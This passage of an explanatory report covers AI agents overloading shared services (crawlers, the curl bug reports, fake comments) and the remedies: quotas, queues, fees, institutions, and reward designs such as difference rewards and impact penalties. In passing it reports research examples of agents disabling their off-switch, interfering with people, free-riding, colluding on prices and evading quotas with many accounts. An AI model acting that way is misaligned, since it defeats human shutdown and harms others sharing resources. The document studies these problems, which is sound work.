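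Some systems need no bids. In *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026), agents whose routes conflict compare how burdensome a detour would be for each of them, and adjust for past detours so that an agent that has made many is less likely to have to make the next one. This works if the agents report the burden truthfully, which is easier to ensure in one company's warehouse than among strangers' assistants.

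Karma also depends on agents expecting to need their credits later. An assistant started for a single job has no use for leftover credits, so it will bid them all unless its account belongs to its principal and carries over to the next job. And if every new account comes with free credits, a principal whose agent can keep opening accounts never has to give way to others to earn them.

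## Quotas, queues and admission rules for AI agents

A charge works only if someone can set and collect it. Most websites, courts and public offices decide who may make requests, how often and in what order, instead of charging for each one.

### Services that human effort used to protect

AI companies use crawlers, programs that copy web pages, to gather training data and answer users' questions. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images and video had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots made about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores near them, but bots also fetch obscure pages that have to come from a central data centre.

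When a crawler collects data for its owner, the site it visits pays for the traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, which cost the site more than $5,000. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers that accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline while competing for training data.

Employers and public bodies have had similar trouble with written submissions. LinkedIn told the New York Times in 2025 that it was receiving about 11,000 job applications a minute, over 45 per cent more than a year earlier, though a weak job market may explain part of the rise. The US National Institutes of Health found that one researcher had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round. It suspected the use of AI in such cases, and from September 2025 it limited each researcher to six applications a year.

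False material in court filings is better documented than excessive numbers of filings. By November 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 cases in which a filing relied on something AI had invented, such as a non-existent judgment. Judges and opponents have to check every citation to find the false ones.

Public consultations on proposed rules were easy to flood with fake comments even before language models. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the US telecoms regulator received on its 2017 internet rules were fake, and that one student had produced 7.7 million of them. Language models make such comments harder to spot because each can be worded differently. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, sent 1,001 AI-written comments on a state health-insurance plan, more than half of the total. Volunteers who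 later tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance.

### Reports of security flaws in curl

The longest record of one project coping with a flood of reports comes from curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws. During 2025 the maintainers received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The share of reports they could confirm fell from over 15 per cent to under 5 per cent, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a Russian news report. On average, they had to read more than 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from fewer than seven.

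Curl's bug bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. That is about $1,150 per flaw, so a report with a 5 per cent chance of success was worth nearly $60 to its sender, who could produce it in minutes. The Linux news site LWN describes several other controls that Stenberg tried first. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them publicly helped, but not enough.

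The curl project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

The invented reports mostly stopped, but curl kept receiving large numbers of reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explains that AI-assisted reports are now typically accurate, so ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he adds that each report takes hours or days to assess, that many are duplicates because several people run the same tools, and that few include a fix. About ten new reports arrived each day for a while that month, according to his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026). If each took three hours to assess,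 one day's reports would take 30 hours.

Curl's maintainers had already refused all reports throughout July so that they could recover. From 26 October they also stopped handling less serious flaws in private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below the "high" severity level, and that making these public lets outsiders help assess and describe them. Attackers can read them too, so the policy saves the maintainers time but sacrifices some security.

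In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed flaws in a single email at the project's request, many with a suggested fix. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, points out that other people with capable AI would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. One organised scan may therefore take less effort to process than dozens of independent ones.

Most reports to curl in 2025 were false, so better checking would have solved the problem. In late 2026, reports are typically accurate but arrive faster than the maintainers can deal with them, and better checking doesn't solve that.

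### Whether effort was a safeguard

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, argue that public administration depends on friction, meaning that the effort of writing a comment or filing an appeal keeps the number of submissions within what staff can read. AI removes most of that effort, but agencies often have a legal duty to process every submission. Each person gains attention by submitting more, so everyone submits more and the process slows down for all of them. No single submission has to be false or harmful, so testing a model's answers one at a time would not reveal the problem.

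They also mention a case without AI, in which activists sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many public records requests after the 2020 US election that the county had to take staff away from running elections. The effort needed to file requests therefore never did much to stop organised, determined people.

The effort of applying did carry some information, however. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on the freelance-work site Freelancer.com and found that employers favoured applicants who tailored their letters to the job, but stopped after language models arrived. In their economic model, making letters useless as a signal reduces hiring of the most able fifth of workers by 19 per cent and raises hiring of the least able fifth by 14 per cent. This supports the argument about friction for job applications, but less so for medical claims, where illness can prevent people with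 strong cases from making the effort.

Agencies can use AI to sort submissions, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that any filter either rejects some genuine people or lets through many of the generated submissions. Suppose an office receives 1,000 genuine comments and 99,000 generated ones. A filter that removes 95 per cent of the generated comments and wrongly removes 5 per cent of the genuine ones leaves 950 genuine comments and 4,950 generated ones. A stricter filter might leave only 99 generated comments but reject comments from 300 real people.

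### Quotas and identity checks

A quota limits how much each user may request or receive. In the earlier example, a weak claim had a 5 per cent chance of success, and filing it 20 times raised that to 64 per cent. A quota of one claim per patient would keep the chance at 5 per cent, but it wouldn't stop patient A from claiming all 40 of the treatment fund's units at once. A limit of 10 units per patient would, and the fund would then treat the other four patients for a total benefit of 20. This is the best result if A would gain 8 from treatment. If A would gain 25, the limit lowers the total benefit by 5, because A's treatment doesn't work with 10 units.

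A quota can also be based on how much the people doing the work can handle. In October curl began limiting each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, whether or not they use AI. Contributors can submit another once the maintainers have dealt with one, so nobody can build up a backlog of their own proposals. The limit does not stop a large number of new contributors from each submitting proposals.

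The usual way to get around a quota is to use several identities. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a system can't in general stop one party from posing as many. Identity checks therefore require something hard to copy, such as a passport or a credential proving that each account belongs to a different person. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend proof of personhood for comments and petitions, in a form that protects privacy.

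Such a check can't show that the person knows what is being sent in their name. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million of the fake comments on the 2017 internet rules, using real people's names without their agreement. People could also rent out their credentials. A check doesn't limit volume by itself, since one verified person can run an agent that files a thousand claims.

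### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how often a user can make requests. A common version gives each user a stock of tokens, say ten, and adds one every second until the stock is full again. Each request uses a token, so the user can make a burst of ten requests but averages no more than one a second over time.

A limit on requests per address protects a server from one runaway program, but not from traffic spread over many addresses. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that crawlers were reaching it from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly in people's homes, and that each address made no more than one request in any period he measured. He was spending 20 to 100 per cent of his working week on the problem.

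A fixed limit also wastes capacity when other users are idle. Serving users in turn avoids this. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second, and in one second four people send 10 each and an agent sends 400. If the service picks requests at random, each person gets about 2 answers and the agent gets about 91. If it takes one request from each user in turn, each person gets all 10 answers and the agent gets the remaining 60. The agent's owner can still get a larger share by opening more accounts.

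### Queues and lotteries

A queue serves people in the order they arrive, so nobody has to judge who needs the resource most. When people have to spend their own time waiting, a queue also discourages those with little to gain. An AI agent can wait without effort, so a queue no longer discourages people who use agents. Pinhas Naor showed in 1969 that people join queues too readily even when they do the waiting themselves, because they consider their own wait but not the delay to those who arrive after them.

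A queue that gives the next free place to whoever asks at the right moment also rewards repeated requests, as in Anthropic's flooded job system. Giving each user a numbered place removes the reason to keep asking. The fastest agents would still get the lowest numbers when booking opens, so a clinic could collect requests for a whole day and treat them as having arrived together. It would then need another way to choose among them.

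One option is a lottery, in which agents gain nothing by acting quickly or exaggerating. Suppose the treatment fund draws the five patients in random order and treats each one if it has enough units left. Patient A has a one in five chance of being drawn first and getting all 40 units. Otherwise, the other four patients get 10 units each.

| How the fund chooses | Average total if A would gain 8 | Average total if A would gain 25 |
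|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 20 | 25 |
| Lottery, one entry each | 17.6 | 21 |
| Lottery, A enters 20 times | 10 | 24.2 |
| Highest stated benefit, A's agent states 25 | 8 | 25 |

The lottery does worse than a fund with perfect information because it ignores how much each patient would gain. If A would gain 8, the lottery still does much better than a fund that believes a false claim. Giving sicker patients more chances would recover part of the loss but also bring back the reason to exaggerate.

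The US lottery for H-1B work visas shows how much duplicate entries can matter. In the 2023 draw, 54 per cent of the 759,000 eligible registrations were for people with more than one registration. The next year, the government selected people, identified by passport or travel document, instead of registrations. Eligible registrations fell to 470,000, and only 10 per cent of them were for people with more than one.

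### Fees and deposits

A submission fee deters anyone who expects to gain less than the fee. The weak claim described earlier is worth 0.4 to A on average, so a fee of 0.5 would deter A from filing it. A patient with a four in five chance of the same benefit would still file, because that claim is worth 6.4.

A deposit of 0.5, which the fund returns if it accepts the claim, works nearly as well and burdens strong claimants less. The weak claimant would lose 0.475 on average, still more than the claim is worth, while the strong claimant would lose only 0.1. The deposit relies on the fund judging claims accurately, but if the fund keeps the deposits it doesn't return, it also gains by rejecting claims.

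Eligible H-1B registrations fell by another 27 per cent when the registration fee rose from $10 to $215 in 2025, though other changes may have contributed. Even a small fee can strongly deter people who file in bulk, but it also keeps out anyone who can't afford it.

Some websites instead require a visitor's browser to do some computation before a page loads. A tool called Anubis, for example, makes the browser solve a small puzzle. When the software project GNOME used it in March 2025, it received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, and only 3 per cent passed. A crawler's owner can still pay for the computing if the pages are valuable enough, and people with old phones wait longer than other readers.

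### Ostrom's principles when the users are agents

Communities have long limited their own use of shared resources without relying on prices or a distant authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements for pastures, forests and irrigation with others that failed, and identified eight features that the successful ones tended to share. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that the evidence broadly supported her list.

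| Ostrom's principle | With fast, anonymous agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries on the resource and who may use it | Fails unless accounts correspond to distinct principals |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Survives, and software can adjust limits as demand changes |
| Users help to make the rules | Survives only if the people behind the agents can take part |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Logs record total use well, but not who is responsible |
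| Penalties that grow with repeated offences | Fails if an offender can return under a new name |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Agents can flood these as well |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Survives, though few groups of agents' users have organised |
| Smaller bodies nested within larger ones | Survives, and suits agents that work across several services |

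One of Ostrom's examples suggests how to set a quota that is hard to evade. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Each villager's quota therefore depended on their hay, which was much harder to fake than a name. A service could similarly tie an agent's allowance to something its principal has only one of, such as a patient record or a tax number.

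Agents can also act so fast that they use up a day's capacity before anyone reads the log. Villagers sharing a pasture could see that a neighbour had too many cows and object before the grass was gone. The first penalty for an agent's overuse therefore has to be automatic, which means it will sometimes fall on the wrong user.

The number of principles that still apply depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can identify and limit its own agents, and firms that share a platform can agree on membership and penalties. On the open internet, an organisation that deploys an agent can apply few of the necessary controls on its own.

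### Giving agents the power to punish and reward

Even when a group can identify its members, somebody has to enforce the rules. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents would enforce them. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which agents could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. In each round an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to its group's pot, which grew by 60 per cent and was then shared equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't track repeat offenders.

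In a group of seven, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it gains about 15 tokens by keeping all 20. If each of the other six agents spends one token to punish it, the free rider loses 18 tokens, which is enough to make contributing worthwhile.

| Model | Average contribution | Agents contributing 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
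| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

Payoffs would have been 52 if everyone had contributed everything and 40 if nobody had contributed or punished. The Llama agents contributed about as much as people did in an earlier experiment, but they earned less than the GPT-4o agents, who never punished. This is probably because each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. The o3-mini agents earned less than the 40 they would have received with no contributions or sanctions, though that result comes from a single run.

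Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less than other models, since o1-mini often argued that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But the instructions gave the models no goal, so the difference in cooperation may partly reflect what each model took the task to be. The models are also now old.

### Reputation, contracts and delegation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several institutions on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told each agent to maximise its own points in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.

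Without any institution, the newer models almost always chose the selfish option. Tewolde and colleagues then let agents play repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners whose past behaviour they could see. In other versions, agents proposed and voted on one of two arrangements:

- A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. If a player who betrays a cooperator has to hand over 2 points, betrayal yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does.
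- A mediator acts for any player who delegates the decision to it. It can cooperate if both players delegate and betray if only one does, so a player gains nothing by refusing to delegate.

| Institution | Share of the possible gain from cooperation | After users switch to better-performing models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' own history and that of their past partners | 23% | Not tested |
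| Reputation, with partners' own history only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, large groups became more selfish because users copied successful neighbours. Here, the same kind of pressure increased cooperation because the institutions made cooperation advantageous. However, the games had only two or three players, and the agents knew that the system would enforce any contract.

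The poor result for reputation matters most for agents that meet as strangers. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. More information about partners made the results worse, perhaps because the models handled long histories badly. Reputation also depends on agents keeping the same identity over time, and Willis and colleagues note that it is harder to apply in games with many players.

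Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same institutions could support collusion, such as the price-fixing in Anthropic's games.

### Mediators that act before agents meet

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose intervening earlier, when people choose which agent to deploy. They treat this choice as a game in which each party picks a model, instructions and tools, and each party's payoff depends on what the others pick.

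In the main example, two firms' agents negotiate a contract. Each firm can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and firm 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Better models increase the value of the deal. The tool makes the deal more efficient but also shifts bargaining power to firm 2.

| Agents deployed | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expensive, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
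| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both cheap, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Firm 1 earns more with the cheap model whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2 always earns most with the cheap model and the tool. They therefore end up with a total of 7.80, although both would earn more with expensive models and no tool. A mediator that bans the tool raises the total to 8.47, but firm 2 earns 0.05 less, so it would resist the ban unless firm 1 shared some of its gain.

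Banning options is one of four kinds of mediation that Madmon and Tennenholtz describe. A mediator can also change payoffs, send recommendations or control information. They illustrate changing payoffs with two firms that need a common communication format but prefer different ones. If both use free-form language, firm 1 gets 5 and firm 2 gets 3. If both use a structured format, the payoffs are reversed, and if the formats differ, each firm loses 2. A mediator can promise to pay firm 1 6 units if it uses free-form language and firm 2 doesn't. Firm 1 then always prefers free-form language and firm 2 does best to match it, so the mediator never has to pay.

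Alternatively, the mediator can toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Neither gains by ignoring the advice, and each gets 4 on average. Such recommendations could also help with overloaded services. In Mori and Johnson's game of four agents and two places, agents that choose independently at equilibrium each succeed in about 28 per cent of rounds. A mediator that picks two agents at random each round would raise this to 50 per cent and prevent overloads. An agent told to wait can't gain by disobeying, because a third request would overload the system.

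A platform that knows what users want and controls that information could give developers different hints, so that their agents suit users on average but don't all behave alike.

These examples are deliberately simple, and Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that each kind of mediation works only in some settings. A platform can ban tools or adjust prices on its own service, but open systems often have no one with that power. Madmon and Tennenholtz also take seriously the objection that intervention can stifle innovation or harm outsiders, and suggest including affected outsiders in the model. Another difficulty is that the most likely mediators are platforms with their own profits to consider.

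### Insurers' conditions for customers' agents

Insurance companies already set terms for the agents that customers send them. On 23 September 2026, the comparison site Insurify blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, objecting that it listed prices without details such as coverage limits, deductibles and eligibility (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*). Insurify said it applies the same standard to every agent and would work with Meta on a version that met its requirements for privacy, security and informed choice.

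Other companies admit agents through a defined interface. According to *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026), the home insurer Kin adopted WebMCP so that ChatGPT can request quotes for homeowners. WebMCP lets a website offer agents specific functions instead of leaving them to click through its pages. By early December, Insurify and its competitor The Zebra had opened their marketplaces to personal agents, subject to conditions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). The insurance company Buddy was testing purchases and payments through agents, and Lemonade was preparing to support agents.

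These conditions mainly concern what agents show customers and do little to limit how many quotes agents request. Insurify's complaint is reasonable, because a customer who sees only a price may well buy the wrong policy. But comparison sites and insurers also have a commercial interest in how their offers appear, and a requirement to show full details could protect them from agents that increase price competition.

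### Who loses when access is tightened

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overwhelmed agencies to respond with more complex forms or paid priority channels, which favour people with money and experience. Complex forms may now be the worst choice, because an agent can complete them easily and the extra work falls mostly on people without one.

Identity checks exclude people without the right documents and discourage those with reason to fear giving their names, such as employees who want to comment on a rule their employer supports. Blocking all agents can shut out disabled people who rely on them to use a website. Sites that block unknown crawlers may also turn away archives and researchers. When curl accepted no reports in July, users who had never submitted one were among those at risk.

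Agencies can reduce some of these losses by waiving fees for people on low incomes, accepting several kinds of identification, and reserving part of their capacity for people who phone or come in person. But the phone may not remain a human channel for long. Guardian Life's technology chief has warned that AI agents are already calling insurers (*AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief*, Insurance Business, 2026).

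## Building concern for others into an agent's objective

Whoever trains an agent can change its goal so that it limits its use of shared resources even where nobody charges it or restricts its access. The oldest method rewards an agent for its effect on everyone's total benefit. Other methods add the benefits of particular people to the agent's reward, or penalise it for changing its surroundings too much. Most of this research dates from 1999 to 2020 and uses simple learning programs in tiny simulated worlds. Researchers have only recently begun to train language models in similar ways.

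### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

A difference reward is global welfare with the agent's action minus global welfare without it. For agent i, this is G(z) − G(z without i), where G is global welfare and z describes what all the agents do. If agent i can't affect the second term, anything it does to raise its own reward raises G by the same amount. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism uses the same comparison to set each agent's charge.

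Suppose 600 of Pigou's 1,000 drivers take the narrow road, and G is the negative of total travel time. Removing one of the 600 saves 1.199 minutes, made up of the driver's own 0.6 and 0.001 for each of the other 599. Removing a driver from the wide road saves exactly 1 minute. A driver therefore has a difference reward of −1.199 on the narrow road and −1 on the wide one, and switches to the wide road even though its own trip gets longer. Drivers keep switching until 500 are left on the narrow road, which minimizes total travel time.

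Giving every driver G itself as a reward, known as a team reward, would also favour the best split, but each driver would struggle to notice its own effect. One driver's switch changes the total by 0.2 minutes. If ten other drivers leave the narrow road in the same round, the total changes by another 1.9 minutes, and the driver can't tell how much of the change it caused. Those ten switches change the driver's difference reward by only 0.02. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the subtraction as removing the noise of the other agents and leaving the agent's own signal.

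*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) compared the rewards on a crowding problem. Each week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night's total value was highest when six agents came and almost nothing when the bar was packed. The agents learned by trial and error from the rewards of their earlier visits.

| Reward for each agent | Typical weekly welfare after 2,000 weeks |
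|---|---|
| Equal share of the chosen night's value (selfish) | 3.25 |
| Total value of all seven nights (team) | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 |

Agents with the team reward eventually reached the best possible total, about 13.2, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. Calculating the team reward also requires the attendance on all seven nights, whereas an agent can work out its difference reward from the attendance on its own night. According to *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), using a team reward in a large data network would require telling every router the throughput of the entire network at every step.

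The winning arrangement put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, where they got almost nothing. This maximises the sum, but few people would choose it for a real bar. A difference reward leads agents to a good outcome only if it is based on a good measure of welfare.

### Working out what would have happened otherwise

Wolpert and colleagues calculated what welfare would be without an agent by deleting its choice from the record and leaving everyone else's choices unchanged. This takes little computation, and it works in the bar because one missing visitor hardly affects the others.

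Simple deletion fails in the treatment fund. Suppose A's agent gets all 40 units for a benefit of 8. Deleting A's treatment from the record leaves the other four patients untreated, so welfare without A appears to be 0, the agent's reward is 8, and it would file the claim. But if A hadn't claimed, the fund would have treated the other four for a total benefit of 20, so the reward should be 8 − 20, or −12. Deletion gives the wrong answer because A's claim changes what the others receive, so the welfare that remains after deletion depends on the agent's choice. To calculate the correct reward, the designer has to know how the fund would have responded without the claim and how much the four would have gained.

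Researchers can't rerun events in robotics or hospitals to see what would have happened otherwise, so they usually estimate it. Teams of language-model agents that communicate in text are easier to study. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that returns to a recorded decision, has the agent send a different message and reruns the rest of the task. This measures the value of a message compared with others the agent could have sent, which is not quite the same as the value of having the agent on the team.

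Re-running everything takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with the length of the record and the number of messages, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes comparisons that need less computation, often because they reuse text already generated during training, to stop agents free-riding on their teammates. *COSAC* (2026) estimates credit for agents that build on one another's work in sequence, and tests the method on science questions and coding tasks.

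These methods all train a team to do a shared job, and G measures only how well the team does it. A team of crawlers could use them to learn to divide the work well and still overload somebody else's website, because G doesn't include the interests of the website's owner.

### Adding other people's benefits to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, include other people directly. In their basic version, the agent finishes its task and others then act in the world it leaves behind. At its final step the agent receives

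α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × (the others' expected future return).

Before that, it receives only α₁ times its own reward. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", and γ is a discount factor like the δ used earlier. The agent is selfish if α₂ = 0 and ignores its own reward if α₁ = 0. Since the agent may not know what the others want, it averages over several possibilities, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

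In the treatment fund, if α₁ is 1 and there is no discounting, A's agent compares A's benefit with α₂ × 20. If claiming the units would gain A 8, the agent holds back when α₂ is above 0.4. If it would gain A 25, the agent holds back only when α₂ is above 1.25. Any weight between 0.4 and 1.25 therefore leads the agent to choose the option with the higher total benefit in both cases. The designer doesn't need to set the weight precisely, but the agent still needs to know that the others would gain about 20.

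A very small weight on others' interests can be enough to make an agent help when helping is easy. In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory with only one key. Every step reduced the score by a point, and the second agent followed a fixed routine.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
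| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish first agent kept the key when it left. Returning it would have lost the first agent 1 point and saved the other agent 90, so the first agent started returning it once α₂, the weight it gave to the other agent's points, exceeded 1/90. When α₂ was above 1, it let the other agent use the key first, which moved 8 points from itself to the other agent without improving the total. The size of the gain depends on the large penalty the researchers chose for failing to make a box, but many real courtesies also help someone else much more than they inconvenience the agent. For example, cancelling an unwanted restaurant booking takes an agent almost no effort and frees a table for someone else.

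Too much concern for one party can harm everyone else. In another example, two agents can take a shortcut through a gardener's plot, but the gardener loses 20 points when an agent walks through. When the first agent gives the gardener a weight of 1, it walks around the plot. When it gives the gardener a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the second agent to take the longer path.

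Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer versions that consider only the worst-off party, or that penalise the agent for leaving others worse off without rewarding it for helping them. When several agents share a doll, an agent using the basic version leaves the doll near most of them. Under the worst-case version, it reduces the distance for whoever is furthest away. Under the version that counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make things harder for somebody.

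The hardest part is finding out what others want. The experiments give the agent this information, and the paper suggests getting it in practice through observation, simulation or surveys. In 2019 Bart Bussmann and colleagues had an agent estimate another's reward by imagining itself in the other's position, which works only if the two want similar things. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues had an assistant protect a person's ability to control their surroundings, without guessing how the person would use it. For the treatment fund, neither method would reveal how much each of the four patients would benefit.

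Different parties' rewards may also be on different scales, so giving each a weight of 1 doesn't necessarily treat them equally. And the basic formula counts the others' losses only when the agent finishes, so an agent that has caused such losses may do best by never finishing.

### Dividing the blame for joint harm

Some harm appears only when several agents act at once. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor doesn't get in anyone's way, but several doing so at once block human workers. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a central monitor that measures the penalty for the robots' joint side effects and divides it among them. The robots then revise their plans.

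A robot's share of the penalty depends on how much it could have reduced that penalty by changing something under its control, such as the size of the shelf it carries. The monitor gives each robot a score of ½(M + N − L), where M is the largest possible penalty, N is the current penalty, and L is the lowest penalty the robot could have achieved by itself. It then divides N among the robots in proportion to their scores. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

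Suppose two robots block a corridor and incur the maximum penalty of 10. The first could have reduced it to 4 by carrying a small shelf, but the second had no alternative. Their scores are 8 and 5, so the first gets 6.2 of the blame and the second gets 3.8. The formula assigns less blame to a robot that is already doing its best, as Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend, but the second robot still gets a sizeable share for something it couldn't prevent.

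On a course where some harm was unavoidable, two real robots spent 40 per cent of the time in harmful states when they considered only their own tasks. The figure was 39 per cent with a difference reward, 47 per cent with a version of the considerate reward, and 10 per cent with blame assignment. The researchers had to adapt the rival methods to the problem, so the versions tested may not be the best possible. The considerate robots probably did badly because their penalties were too small to make them careful. In simulations with larger groups, blame assignment also did best when only half of the robots revised their plans.

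These robots put their tasks first and reduce harm only as far as the tasks allow. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses the order, so that an agent first rules out actions that do unacceptable harm and then pursues its own objective with those that remain. Both approaches can lead to worse results for the group in the treatment fund example. An agent that puts its task first always claims the 40 units, even when A would gain only 8 and the group as a whole would lose 12. If the agent strictly refuses to deprive the other four, it never claims the units, so the group misses a net gain of 5 when A would gain 25. Weighing A's benefit against that of the other four avoids both mistakes, but it requires much better information than following a strict order of priorities.

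### Penalising an agent's impact

If an agent can't find out what others want, its designer can penalise it for large changes of any kind. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the best-known version, attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue each extra goal after acting with how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by a scaling factor and multiplied by a weight, λ.

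For example, suppose an agent could score 10 on one extra goal and 6 on another if it does nothing, but 4 and 7 if it pushes a crate into a corner. The scores change by 6 and 1, for a total of 7. Dividing this by 16, the total score for doing nothing, and multiplying by the researchers' default λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.29, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

Penalizing improvements as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals discourages it from gaining power. An agent that disables its own off-switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that is about to shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

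Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent failed three by irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its off-switch. The full method, using random extra goals, passed all five. However, it used a perfect model of each world, and a version without one still disabled the off-switch. With the weight λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

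*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible. Used alone, this reward gave the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one test, a person was about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. Eaten sushi is no use for future tasks, so the agent took it off the belt first. The researchers corrected this by crediting the agent only for tasks that would still have been possible if it had done nothing. With this correction, the agent avoided both interference and unwanted side effects in every test small enough for exact calculation. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the calculation was less reliable and still caused about one side effect per run in the hardest test.

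Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that both methods protect the agent's own future options. Other people benefit only when they happen to need the same things. For example, an agent that takes a factory's only key can still do any job that requires it, but no one else can.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer could in principle represent people outside the task, such as the owner of a website the agent uses.

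### Why a limit on each agent fails in a crowd

Suppose a designer ignores small impacts by penalising an agent only when it takes more than 1 per cent of a shared reserve. If 1,000 agents each take 0.1 per cent, they empty the reserve without any of them being penalised. Lowering the limit to 0.05 per cent saves half the reserve until another 1,000 agents arrive. To protect the reserve, the designer has to lower the limit as the number of agents grows. The limit is then a quota, and setting it requires someone to count the agents.

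A penalty on every unit taken closes that gap, but the right size of the penalty still depends on what the other agents are doing. In the earlier server example, an extra unit of use does a total of 7.5 in harm to the other three agents if each is using 2.5 units, and none if they are idle. An agent that examines only its own impact can't tell which situation it is in.

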